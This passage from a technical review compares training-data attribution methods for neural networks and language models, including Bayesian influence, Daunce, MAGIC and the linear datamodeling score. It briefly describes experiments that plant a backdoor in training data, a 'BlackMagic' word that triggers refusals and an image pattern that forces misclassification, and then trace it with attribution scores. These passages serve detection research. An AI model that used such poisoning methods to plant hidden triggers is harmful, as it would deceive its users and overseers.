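Mlodozeniec and colleagues made the distribution itself the object of study. Each training run draws one model from it, and each model gives a value of the observable. *Distributional attribution* predicts how the distribution of these values changes when someone removes data, and an example's influence is some measure of the difference between the two distributions. They consider three measures:

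- the change in the mean
- the change in the variance
- the Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square distance that the values must move to turn one distribution into the other

Suppose that every training run produces a chatbot that refuses the question about household cleaners half the time. With example A deleted, every run produces one that refuses 40% of the time. With example B deleted, half the runs produce a chatbot that refuses 10% of the time, and the other half produce one that refuses 90% of the time. The mean influence of A is 10 percentage points, and that of B is zero. Measured by Wasserstein distance, A's influence is 10 points and B's is 40.

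An example can have this kind of effect if it is the only one that determines how the model should behave in some region. Without it, different runs make different predictions there, and their errors can cancel on average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such a case when they fit a curve to a small set of points. Removing one point changed the mean prediction the most. Removing another changed the mean only modestly but made the predictions of different runs spread much farther apart.

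To see how much the choice of measure matters, they ranked 20 random deletions, each removing a tenth of the data, and estimated the effects from 50 training runs per deletion. The top tenth by mean and the top tenth by variance overlapped by 8% for the concrete data and 11% for handwritten digits, compared with 10% expected by chance. The top tenths by mean and by Wasserstein distance overlapped by about half.

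The practical method trains a set of models on the full data, then uses influence functions or unrolled differentiation to estimate how each model would have differed without the example. Comparing the original models with the estimated ones predicts how the distribution would change, without retraining on the reduced data. In one test with handwritten digits, influence functions correctly identified examples whose removal would reduce the variance. In the broader comparison, though, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well.

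Of the three measures, the local Bayesian influence function corresponds to the change in the mean, as Kreer and colleagues point out. A similar identity gives the rate of change in the variance:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Var}_a(\phi)}{\partial a_i} = -\mathrm{Cov}_a\big((\phi - \bar\phi)^2,\, \ell_i\big)$$

The recorded losses are enough to calculate this too. In the earlier table of three copies, the covariance on the right is 0.417, so raising the example's factor by 0.1 should lower the variance of the query's loss by 0.042, and the actual fall is 0.047. An investigator could therefore use the same draws to look for examples that make the copies agree about a query, although the copies all come from near one checkpoint rather than from separate training runs.

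### One checkpoint or many runs

Suppose that 60% of training runs produce a chatbot that answers the question about cleaners, with a loss of 3 on the refusal, and 40% produce one that refuses, with a loss of 1. The average loss on the refusal is then 2.2. Without a certain training example, the split would be 70% to 30% and the average would be 2.4. The example made refusal more common without changing the loss within either group. Sampling around a chatbot that refuses would give the example a score of zero, because all the sampled copies refuse too.

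The covariance over a full posterior has a part for each kind of effect. If the posterior consists of separate groups of models with probabilities $p_k$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \ell_i) = \sum_k p_k\,\mathrm{Cov}_k(\phi, \ell_i) \;+\; \mathrm{Cov}\big(\bar\phi_k,\, \bar\ell_{i,k}\big)$$

where the last term is the covariance between the groups' average losses. A local score estimates roughly one of the covariances in the sum. It omits the other groups and the last term, which describes how the data affect the kind of model that training produces.

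This restriction is reasonable when the question is about one deployed model, since averages over runs partly describe models that nobody uses. The restriction matters more when an investigator wants to change the data for the next model. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, show how little the scores of individual examples can carry over to another model. They trained small language models on web text and synthetic arithmetic, and used unrolled differentiation to score each block of text. They evaluated the scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between losses predicted from the scores and losses measured after retraining on random subsets. Over 100-step stretches in their larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99, so the scores were very accurate for that run.

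When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09), but the types of text with the most extreme scores stayed the same. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful and most harmful blocks as in the training data. Lee and colleagues didn't test Bayesian influence, but their result suggests that a local score could be right about one model and still be a poor guide to which individual examples to remove before training another. Scores for whole categories of data may be more reliable for that purpose.

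### Covariances across fine-tuned copies

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Daunce*, also calculate covariances of losses over altered copies of one model, but they make the copies by fine-tuning. For each copy, they draw a random subset $D_k$ of the training data and a random number $\xi_i$ between 0 and 1 for each example in it. They then continue training from the finished weights $w^*$ to minimise

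$$\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{i \in D_k}\Big(\ell_i(w) - 2\xi_i\,\nabla\ell_i(w^*)^\top(w - w^*)\Big)$$

At the starting point, example $i$ contributes $(1 - 2\xi_i)\nabla\ell_i(w^*)$ to the gradient. The factor $1 - 2\xi_i$ lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero, so the examples' gradients push each copy randomly, but the copies don't tend to move in any one direction overall. After training, the score for two examples is the covariance of their losses across the copies. The score has no minus sign, so a positive value means that the example helps.

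Pan and colleagues show that, for small movements, the score is approximately proportional to the classical influence without its minus sign. Their derivation replaces the average outer product of the examples' gradients with the Hessian. This replacement is accurate for a model that matches the true data distribution, but only approximate for most trained networks. The covariance identity behind Bayesian influence does not require this replacement, but it holds for draws from a posterior, which Daunce's copies are not.

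The source of the noise also affects which directions the copies move in. In the earlier model that predicts $u + v$, every measurement's gradient pushes both weights equally, so all of Daunce's copies keep the same difference between $u$ and $v$. SGLD adds noise to each weight separately, so the difference drifts until the penalty limits it. Daunce's copies are therefore less likely to drift in directions that the data don't constrain. They are also independent given the original model, whereas successive copies in an SGLD chain are very similar. But each copy requires a short training run instead of one step, and the learning rate and number of steps determine how far the copies move. Those settings raise much the same problem as the localization strength $\gamma$.

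Pan and colleagues tested the method on the image dataset CIFAR-10 with 200 copies of a ResNet-9, each fine-tuned for one pass over a random 30% of the data. The LDS was 0.124 with covariances and 0.130 with correlations, about as high as for EK-FAC and higher than for TRAK and LoGra, another method that compresses gradients. They ran TRAK on one model without its usual averaging, which puts it at a disadvantage. Most of the improvement from adding copies came from the first few dozen.

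For language models with seven and eight billion weights, Daunce made 100 copies by training a small set of added weights for 30 steps. The paper tested its scores by removing the highest-scoring examples from a set of 20,000 and repeating the fine-tuning. Removing Daunce's choices made the model fail more of the mathematics problems it had previously answered correctly than removing LoGra's choices did. On an instruction-following test, LoGra's choices did slightly more damage when 5,000 examples were removed, but Daunce's did more when the removals were larger.

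A simplified version drops the gradient term and uses only the random subsets. It therefore works on models whose weights are secret, as long as the provider offers fine-tuning and reports token probabilities. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned three of OpenAI's smaller GPT models on 5,000 exam questions, 500 of which contained the word "BlackMagic" and had a refusal as the answer. They used 50 further copies of each model to score the training examples, and the top-scoring examples for such refusals consistently included questions with that word. This shows the method can work without access to the weights, but searching the data for the unusual word would have found the same questions.

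### Uncertainty that the data remove

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the prediction for a query would be without it. They get this from one trained network by treating it as linear in its weights near their trained values. With normally distributed weights, the predictions then form a *Gaussian process*, in which the predictions for any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Formulas give the variance of each prediction, so there is no need to sample models. If the variance for the query is $v$ with all the data and $v_{-S}$ without the set $S$, the score is

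$$\tfrac12 \log\frac{v_{-S}}{v}$$

This is the increase in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. In the one-weight model with the measurements 1, 2 and 6, the variance of $w$ is $\tfrac13$, and removing any one of them raises it to $\tfrac12$, so each measurement scores 0.20. For predicting a new measurement of 5, the Bayesian influence of the 6 is −2.06, so it helps, while that of the 2 is +0.61, so it does harm. The uncertainty score is the same for both because it has no sign and doesn't depend on the labels. It can identify data that made a model's prediction for a query more certain, but not whether they raised or lowered that prediction.

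The method's main advantage is that it accounts for redundancy within a set of examples. The ordinary influence score of a set is the sum of its examples' scores, so two copies of the same example count twice. Tailor and colleagues choose examples one at a time, and once they have chosen one copy, the other removes little further uncertainty. For large datasets, they use a score that takes less computation, which is the uncertainty a set would remove if it were the only training data. The two scores rank sets the same way when the assumed noise in the data is large.

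In one test, they added a small pattern to 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and changed those images' labels, so that the network misclassified any image with the pattern. For each query, 50 training images had the relevant pattern. The top 50 by uncertainty score included an average of 100% of them, while EK-FAC's top 50 included 5.8%. Ranking images by similarity of internal activity found 98.5%, so the uncertainty score showed little advantage over this much simpler method in this test.

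The lower-compute score was more clearly useful for choosing a small training set. A network trained on 500 images chosen by this score reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for images chosen at random and 23.2% for images chosen by EK-FAC. Much of EK-FAC's deficit came from choosing too many images of some classes and too few of others, but the lower-compute score still did better when every method had to choose the same number of images from each class.

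| Method | Source of randomness | Models needed | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Bayesian influence | Noise added to the weights around one checkpoint | One trained model and 400 to 15,000 sampled copies | Rate at which the average query loss near the checkpoint changes with an example's weight |
| Repeated leave-one-out retraining | Starting weights or batches | Ten runs with the example and ten without | Effect of deletion compared with the noise between runs |
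| f-INE | Batches within one run | One training run | How easily a test on the query's loss could detect the removal |
| Distributional attribution | Starting weights and batches | 50 runs for groups of examples, hundreds for single ones | Change in the mean, variance or whole distribution across runs |
| Daunce | Random subsets and random pushes from the examples' gradients | One trained model and 50 to 200 fine-tuned copies | How far two losses vary together, as an approximation to classical influence |
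| Uncertainty score | Gaussian process around one checkpoint | One trained model | Uncertainty about the query that removing a set of examples would add |

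## What the scores show on images and on single tokens

After calculating the covariances, an investigator usually looks at the training examples that rank highest for a query. Kreer and colleagues did this with photographs and single tokens, using the normalized BIF, which replaces the covariance of two losses with their correlation.

### From covariance to correlation

A covariance grows with the spread of both losses. An example whose loss varies widely across the sampled copies of the model, perhaps because it is long or has a wrong label, can therefore rank high for many queries even if its loss is only weakly correlated with theirs. A correlation divides the covariance by both spreads. Only the division by each example's spread can change the ranking for a given query, but that change can be large.

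Suppose the loss on a chatbot's refusal has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the copies, and three training examples have the following scores.

| Example | Standard deviation of its loss | Correlation with the refusal's loss | BIF | Normalized BIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.6 | −0.006 | −0.6 |
| C | 4 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Giving A a tenth more weight would lower the average loss on the refusal by about 0.06. Doing the same with B would lower it by 0.0006, yet A and B have the same normalized score, the correlation. C ranks below B, although C's effect is a hundred times as large. Someone choosing data to remove therefore needs the covariance. The correlation is more useful for finding examples the model handles similarly.

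The variance of an example's loss across the sampled copies can help identify mislabelled data. In an experiment from *The Loss Kernel*, Inception-v1 was trained on a version of ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) in which 1,000 images had random wrong labels, so the network had to memorise those images individually. Their losses had an average variance of 2.138, against 1.112 for the other images, and variance alone was enough to tell most of the mislabelled images from the rest. Normalising the scores removes this signal, because every example has a correlation of 1 with itself.

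### Agreement and disagreement on images

For Inception-v1, the Bayesian scores and EK-FAC mostly agree on which training images help. Kreer and colleagues show the highest- and lowest-ranked images for four queries: a lemon, a rotary phone, a fox terrier and a bird. Both methods rank the same image first for three of the four. Some agreement is expected, because the leading term of the local Bayesian score is the damped influence function, which EK-FAC approximates.

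Many of the top images share the query's label. Others come from similar categories, such as oranges and apples for the lemon, a camera for the phone, and other wire-haired breeds for the terrier. Kreer and colleagues suggest that a network learns broad categories before fine ones. Early in training, any picture of fruit might teach it to raise the probability of every fruit label, which would lower the loss on all pictures of fruit.

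The two methods sometimes disagree about the sign of an influence. According to the Bayesian scores, oranges help with the lemon, but according to EK-FAC they do harm, and a similar reversal occurs for the bird. Kreer and colleagues think both may be right. At a coarse level, an orange helps the network recognise fruit, but at a fine level "orange" and "lemon" compete for probability, so more training on oranges makes the network slightly worse at lemons. On this account, the Bayesian scores measured influence at the coarse level because of the sampler settings. They didn't test this, but propose varying the settings to see whether the sign changes.

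Another possible explanation is that the losses on all images rise and fall together to some extent, because the sampler's noise damages the whole network. That would raise every correlation and could make an orange look helpful when its specific effect is harmful.

Either explanation would also account for the shortage of strongly harmful images in the Bayesian rankings. The lowest-ranked images typically have scores about a tenth the size of the highest-ranked ones, whereas EK-FAC's lowest and highest scores are often similar in size. The lowest-ranked images are also harder to interpret than EK-FAC's. Unrelated images should have correlations near zero, so if few images have real negative effects, random error will largely determine which ones come last. This makes the Bayesian method less useful for finding harmful data, such as training examples that make a chatbot less likely to refuse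 a dangerous request.

### A map of related inputs

In *The Loss Kernel*, Maxwell Adam, Zach Furman and Jesse Hoogland dropped the distinction between training examples and queries. They calculated the covariance of losses for every pair in a set of inputs, which can include inputs the model never saw in training. This table of covariances is the *loss kernel*. It has no minus sign, so positive values mean two losses rise and fall together. To draw a map, they converted each correlation $R$ to a distance, $1 - R$, and used a standard program to place inputs with small distances between them close together.

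The first test used a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. If the tasks depend on separate weights, the localized posterior splits into two independent parts, so the covariance between a loss from one task and a loss from the other must be zero. Across 10,000 problems, the covariances between tasks were close to zero, and the map had one cluster for each task. A small third cluster contained divisions of zero, for which the answer is always zero. This matches what the theory predicts for separate mechanisms, although nobody had established that this network uses separate weights.

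The map for Inception-v1 covered 10,000 photographs that the network had not trained on, and took three hours to compute on four A100 GPUs. Animals and objects occupied different regions, with fruit and vegetables between them. Within the animal region, dogs, primates, birds and insects formed separate groups. An image's 30 nearest neighbours were more likely than chance to belong to the same branch of WordNet, the dictionary hierarchy that supplies ImageNet's categories. Maps from earlier in training first showed a rough division between animals and objects, then distinct groups such as dogs, which fits the suggestion that networks learn broad categories first.

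The search for neighbours used to draw the maps excluded pairs of images with the same label. At some settings, noise in the weights of the output layer makes the losses on all images with a given label rise or fall together. This happens even in an untrained network, where ten steps of SGLD were enough to recover every image's label from the correlations. These correlations don't depend on the content of the pictures, though they are in a sense real, since one training step on a picture of a dog would make an untrained network more likely to answer "dog" to anything. A fox terrier at the top of the list for another fox terrier is therefore weak evidence that the method has detected what the network learned. An orange at the top of the list for a lemon is better evidence because the two images have different labels.

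The paper also varied the localization strength $\gamma$, which bears on the coarse and fine explanation. With $\gamma = 100$, an image's neighbours tended to match its colour. As $\gamma$ rose to 1,300, colour mattered less and the WordNet category mattered more. So the penalty affects what kind of similarity the scores measure, as Kreer and colleagues' idea requires. But colour is not a broad category like fruit, and nobody checked whether the score between lemons and oranges changed sign.

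Adam, Furman and Hoogland describe the kernel as a way to find correlations and suggest causal hypotheses, which other experiments must then test. The covariance identity gives the kernel's entries a causal meaning only within the posterior.

### Token by token

A language model's loss on a text is a sum over tokens, so each token of a training text has its own Bayesian influence on each token of a query. This influence is minus the covariance of the two token losses. It measures how the loss on the query token would change if training gave slightly more weight to the loss on the training token, with the surrounding text unchanged.

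One run of the model on a text gives the loss on every token, so the model copies sampled to score whole texts can also be used to score single tokens. Kreer and colleagues used 400 training texts of 150 tokens each in their timing experiments. With a 100-token query, the full matrix of token-to-token scores would have about six million entries, all from the same set of draws. Summing the covariances in the block for two texts gives the influence of one on the other. Correlations don't add, so normalized token scores can't be summed to give the score for a text.

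EK-FAC's per-token score measures the effect of each training token on the entire query. The Bayesian equivalent is the sum of that training token's scores over all the query's tokens. EK-FAC could in principle produce the full matrix of scores between training tokens and query tokens, but it would have to backpropagate the gradient for each training token separately, which takes far more memory and time.

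Kreer and colleagues plotted correlations between tokens for Pythia-2.8B, using texts from the Pile, the model's training data. "She" correlated strongly with its French translation "elle", and "3" with "three". The word "objectives" correlated with "goals", "motives" and the first part of "Maximizing". Other related tokens were countries, years, technical terms or words of the same part of speech. These pairs share little or no spelling, so the scores reflect more than matching strings.

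However, the pairs are selected illustrations, and random error is large enough to matter. By the same reasoning as for the ResNet-9 runs, the standard error of a correlation from these 5,000 draws is between 0.014 and 0.27. Chance alone wouldn't favour translations and synonyms, so there is probably a real signal, but a single high correlation is unreliable. Lee, Smith and colleagues followed influence through training using averages over whole classes of tokens, which are less affected by random error.

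The results were much harder to interpret for a complete answer. Kreer and colleagues took a query from Grosse and colleagues in which an assistant describes its "objective function" as helping people, and ranked the 400 training texts by their influence on the whole answer. Neither the Bayesian scores nor EK-FAC picked out texts obviously related to it. The top Bayesian scores came largely from repeated or related tokens, such as full stops, "for" and "to", or "service" in the text and "services" in the answer. Kreer and colleagues point out that the model is small and that the 400 texts may not include anything relevant. Adding up token scores also lets many common words outweigh a few meaningful ones. Scores for the few tokens where a chatbot's refusal begins may therefore reveal more about why it refuses than the score for its whole reply.

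### Whether plausible examples are influential

How relevant a training example looks is an unreliable guide to whether it affected the model. Sindlinger and colleagues tested how often attribution methods find the data a model learned something from. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence they could find containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact removed. They then checked whether the methods ranked the removed sentences high, using only queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong.

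The experiments used GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They covered gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction), but not Bayesian influence. For the model trained on the most data, the table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the pattern.

| Pattern | Queries | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
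|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

The best result on facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, was 35% with a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text and 26% with Wikipedia. BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by shared words, was perfect at finding sentences with "himself" and similar words, but did worse than the best attribution method on facts and on two of the other three patterns.

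These figures come from favourable conditions. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". Investigators seldom have such a pair, and without one the rankings were clearly worse for "anymore" and "himself". The study also used a single random seed and searched a sample of about five million sentences.

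For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues had scaled every gradient to length one, which gives a lot of weight to a single mention in a very short text. The normalized BIF could have the same bias, because it also discards the size of an example's effect.

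A model can learn about a grammatical pattern from sentences that don't contain it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". To test this, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained small transformers on Wikipedia and ranked the sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that show it directly, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained again. For every pattern and in all five models, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25, which measures resemblance in vocabulary, reduced accuracy less than removing those chosen by influence.

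Their score divides an EK-FAC influence by a measure of the example's gradient:

$$\frac{q^\top B\, g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^\top B\, g_i}}$$

Here $q$ is the query's gradient, $g_i$ is the example's, and $B$ approximates the inverse Hessian. If the posterior is normal with covariance matrix $B$ and the losses are nearly linear, the numerator is the covariance of the two losses and the denominator is the standard deviation of the example's loss. Apart from the sign, the score then ranks examples as the normalized BIF does. The retraining result therefore gives some reason to think that normalized scores can identify influential groups of data. However, Dai and colleagues did not test Bayesian influence, and the approximation may fail for sampled copies far from the trained model.

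No one has run a comparable test of the link between "She" and "elle" in Pythia-2.8B. Such a test would require training a second model without the French text and checking whether its predictions of "She" differ.

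## Accuracy and cost compared with other attribution methods

Retraining without one set of texts can check a single explanation. The standard way to compare attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced alongside TRAK.

### The linear datamodeling score

The sum of an attribution method's scores over a random subset of the training data gives a prediction of the query's loss after training on that subset. Suppose four training examples influence the loss on a chatbot's refusal by −0.4 (A), −0.1 (B), 0 (C) and 0.2 (D). Someone trains four new models on two of these examples each and measures each model's loss on the refusal.

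| Training subset | Sum of influences | Predicted rank | Measured loss | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| A, C | −0.4 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B, D | 0.1 | 3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| C, D | 0.2 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |

The sums are not themselves losses, because they lack the right constant and often the right scale, so the LDS compares only the order. If $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of subset $k$, the rank correlation over $m$ subsets is

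$$1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 4}{4 \cdot 15} = 0.6$$

A method that orders the subsets perfectly gets 1, and random scores get about 0. The LDS averages this correlation over all queries. Park and colleagues consider 100 to 500 retrained models enough for a good estimate.

The definition that Kreer and colleagues print in their appendix calculates the correlation the other way round. It takes one subset at a time, correlates the predicted and measured losses across queries, and averages the result over subsets. Let $f_q(S_k)$ be the measured loss on query $q$ after training on subset $S_k$, and $g_q(S_k)$ the sum of scores. With $Q$ queries and $K$ subsets, the two definitions are

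$$\frac1Q\sum_{q}\operatorname{corr}_k\big(f_q(S_k),\, g_q(S_k)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1K\sum_{k}\operatorname{corr}_q\big(f_q(S_k),\, g_q(S_k)\big)$$

with Park's on the left and Kreer's on the right. The left-hand version measures how well a method predicts which training data lower the loss on a given query. The right-hand version measures how well it predicts which queries have a high loss in a given model. Much of that depends on the queries themselves, since a blurry photograph is hard to classify whichever images the network trained on. Two invented methods show how far the versions can diverge.

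| Query | Measured loss on subsets 1, 2, 3 | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Medium | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | −0.6, −0.5, −0.4 | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 |
| Hard | 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 | −0.9, −0.8, −0.7 | 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 |

Method X predicts the effect of the data perfectly, so its standard LDS is 1, but its score under the printed formula is −1. Method Y gets every effect backwards and has the opposite scores. If Kreer and colleagues' code follows the printed formula, their numbers aren't comparable with anyone else's, and even the comparison between methods within their paper partly reflects how difficult the queries are.

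Randomness in retraining also affects the LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much it lowers the score. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of a query's loss between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance of its average loss between subsets. With $R$ runs per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks by a factor of

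$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

and the rank correlation shrinks similarly. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With one run per subset, a perfect method would therefore score only about 0.48 on the image task, but 0.85 on the language task. Five runs per subset would raise these to 0.77 and 0.96.

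Vary and colleagues propose training at least twice on each subset, estimating the noise from the differences between the runs, and subtracting its contribution to the variance. This reproduced the usual five-run scores with two to five times fewer retrainings. A second correction, for the bias from ranking only a few subsets, made 32 subsets as informative as 96 on the image task. Published tests of Bayesian influence predate both corrections.

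### Retraining tests of Bayesian influence

**Image classification.** Kreer and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 with about two million weights on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images and used all 10,000 test images as queries. They calculated scores from this one network with Bayesian influence, EK-FAC, TRAK and gradient similarity. They then trained 100 networks from scratch on random subsets, each containing 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of the images under study, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

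Bayesian influence and EK-FAC had similar scores throughout. EK-FAC scored slightly higher when the set of images under study was large, though the difference was within the margin of error, and Bayesian influence scored higher when the set was small. Both did better than TRAK and gradient similarity. Kreer and colleagues ran TRAK without its usual averaging, to match the other methods, so its result is weak evidence of how well TRAK can perform.

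The lead on small sets may come from the covariance's sensitivity to the shape of the loss beyond its curvature, or from errors in EK-FAC's approximation. Kreer and colleagues mention the first explanation but say they can't rule out the second. The second is quite plausible for this network, because EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, which make up most of a ResNet. Wang and colleagues found that EK-FAC's accuracy improved especially strongly on a ResNet-9 once they corrected its errors. Matching EK-FAC is therefore easier on a convolutional network than on other kinds.

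According to the published settings, the retrained networks also made only one pass over their data, while the network that supplied the scores made eight. If the images under study make up a tenth of the training set and each subset contains a tenth of those images, a subset has 475 images, less than half a batch. Training on it would take a single step after the short warm-up on other images. The small-set results may therefore show how well the methods predict the start of training, which matters less to someone studying a finished model.

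The scores varied widely from seed to seed, but within each seed the scores for Bayesian influence, EK-FAC and gradient similarity rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions don't capture the real effect of individual examples. Noise from retraining could also explain this pattern. Within a seed, every method is scored against the same 100 retrained networks, so an unlucky set of runs lowers all the scores at once. Averaging over 10,000 queries doesn't remove this effect, because the queries share those runs.

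Sampler settings mattered little on this task. Kreer and colleagues tried 40 combinations of burn-in, inverse temperature and localization strength. With a burn-in of 100 steps, the LDS was stable at settings where the sampled losses had levelled off, but the chains diverged at some settings.

The other test was on language modelling and used Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned it for one pass over 4,096 sequences of Wikipedia text, each 1,024 tokens long, and used 256 further sequences as queries. They retrained it 100 times, each time on a random half of the data.

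| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

Bayesian influence scored half as high as EK-FAC and well below gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. Its LDS of 0.110 was the best result of a wide search over sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues chose the settings by their LDS on this same test, so the figure is probably a little high. Averaging the losses over each sequence before correlating them gave the same LDS as averaging the covariances of single tokens.

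The reported standard deviations suggest that the code may have used the standard formula for the Pythia scores, not the printed one. They are close to 0.10, which is about how much correlations across 100 subsets would vary by chance alone. Correlations across 256 queries would vary by about 0.06 or less.

Kreer and colleagues blame the low score on the sampler, because nobody yet understands how its settings interact in language models. The theory gives this some support. Under a very strong penalty, the exact local score approaches gradient similarity. Under a weaker one, it approaches damped influence if the loss is nearly quadratic. A result below both methods therefore suggests error in the estimates more than a fault in the definition. By the same reasoning as for the ResNet-9 runs, a single correlation from the 1,200 draws in this test has a standard error between 0.03 and 0.13.

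Varying only the attention weights, as well as the choice of sampler, could explain why the Bayesian scores fall short of EK-FAC. The sampled copies of the model were identical in every other layer, so more draws wouldn't recover the influence that passes through those layers. No one has yet shown a Bayesian score that matches EK-FAC on a language model, and retraining noise is a weak explanation for this if $\lambda$ is as low for Pythia as it is for GPT-2.

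In the ICLR version of their abstract, Kreer and colleagues claim "state-of-the-art results on predicting retraining experiments". The image results support only the narrower claim that the method is about as accurate as EK-FAC on one small convolutional network. The language result contradicts the general claim, and the researchers didn't test the method against the more accurate existing alternatives.

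### ASTRA, SOURCE and MAGIC

ASTRA iteratively corrects EK-FAC's approximation. Wang and colleagues tested it on seven tasks, with 100 queries and 100 random halves of the training data, and averaged the retrained models' losses over several seeds. For GPT-2 alone this took 1,000 fine-tuning runs. ASTRA's LDS was about 0.5 on many tasks, and averaging its scores over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. On the ResNet-9, ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6, while EK-FAC reached 0.25.

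Averaging over models helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues suggest that a method loses accuracy both from inverting the curvature matrix badly and from assumptions such as a unique minimum. Averaging reduces only the error from those assumptions, so it helps most once the inversion is accurate. It might also help Bayesian influence functions if someone combined chains from several separately trained models, but the result would no longer describe a single checkpoint.

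SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), is a simplified form of unrolled differentiation. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats curvature and gradients as constant within each. Unlike an influence function, it can account for the learning-rate schedule and when each example was used in training. It also gives less influence to directions of low curvature, in which the weights had too little time to reach the new minimum.

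*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the exact derivative of the query's final loss with respect to each training example's factor. It starts from the gradient of that loss at the end of training and works backwards through the saved steps. At each step, it calculates how the final loss depends on the weights before that step and on the factor of each example in the batch. For each example, adding up the derivatives with respect to its factor over all steps gives the total derivative. This is the influence defined at the start of this reference, but calculated for the actual training run instead of an idealised minimum.

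When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and retrained a ResNet-9, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. On the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, because it extrapolates in a straight line from an exact derivative.

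Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the image test over ten seeds in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* and got similar but somewhat lower results. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution. They ran four methods on the same fine-tuned GPT-2, with 50 queries and 400 retrained models.

| Model and data | Source | Retraining | LDS |
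|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues | Random halves, several seeds | ASTRA with averaging 0.6, EK-FAC 0.25 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% removed, same randomness | MAGIC 0.96, existing methods 0.25 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues | 1% or 5% removed, same randomness | MAGIC 0.91 or 0.78 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | Quirke and colleagues | 400 retrained models | MAGIC 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26, TrackStar 0.18 |
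| GPT-2-style model, TinyStories | Chen and colleagues | 1% or 5% removed, same randomness | MAGIC 0.995 or 0.996 |
| Pythia-14M, Wikipedia | Kreer and colleagues | Random halves | EK-FAC 0.22, gradient similarity 0.20, Bayesian influence 0.11 |

Only numbers in the same row are directly comparable. For example, EK-FAC scored 0.25 on the ResNet-9 here but about half that in the Daunce experiments, which used the same kind of network and the same dataset.

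The largest difference between the tests is how they handle randomness in training. Ilyas and Engstrom retrained with the same starting weights and batch order as the original run, so only the removed data changed. They call this single-model attribution. Without retraining noise, a score near 1 is possible. The test also includes effects specific to one run, which MAGIC can track but a method that uses only the final weights can't. ASTRA's test averages over many runs, so its score of 0.6 and MAGIC's 0.96 measure different things.

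For someone investigating a deployed chatbot, the right question is arguably the single-model one of whether that chatbot would have refused if its training had omitted particular examples. This question is also the closest to the purpose of local Bayesian influence, which describes one checkpoint. Nobody has published a single-model test of Bayesian influence. Such a test would remove the retraining noise that obscures the CIFAR-10 results and would need only one retraining per subset.

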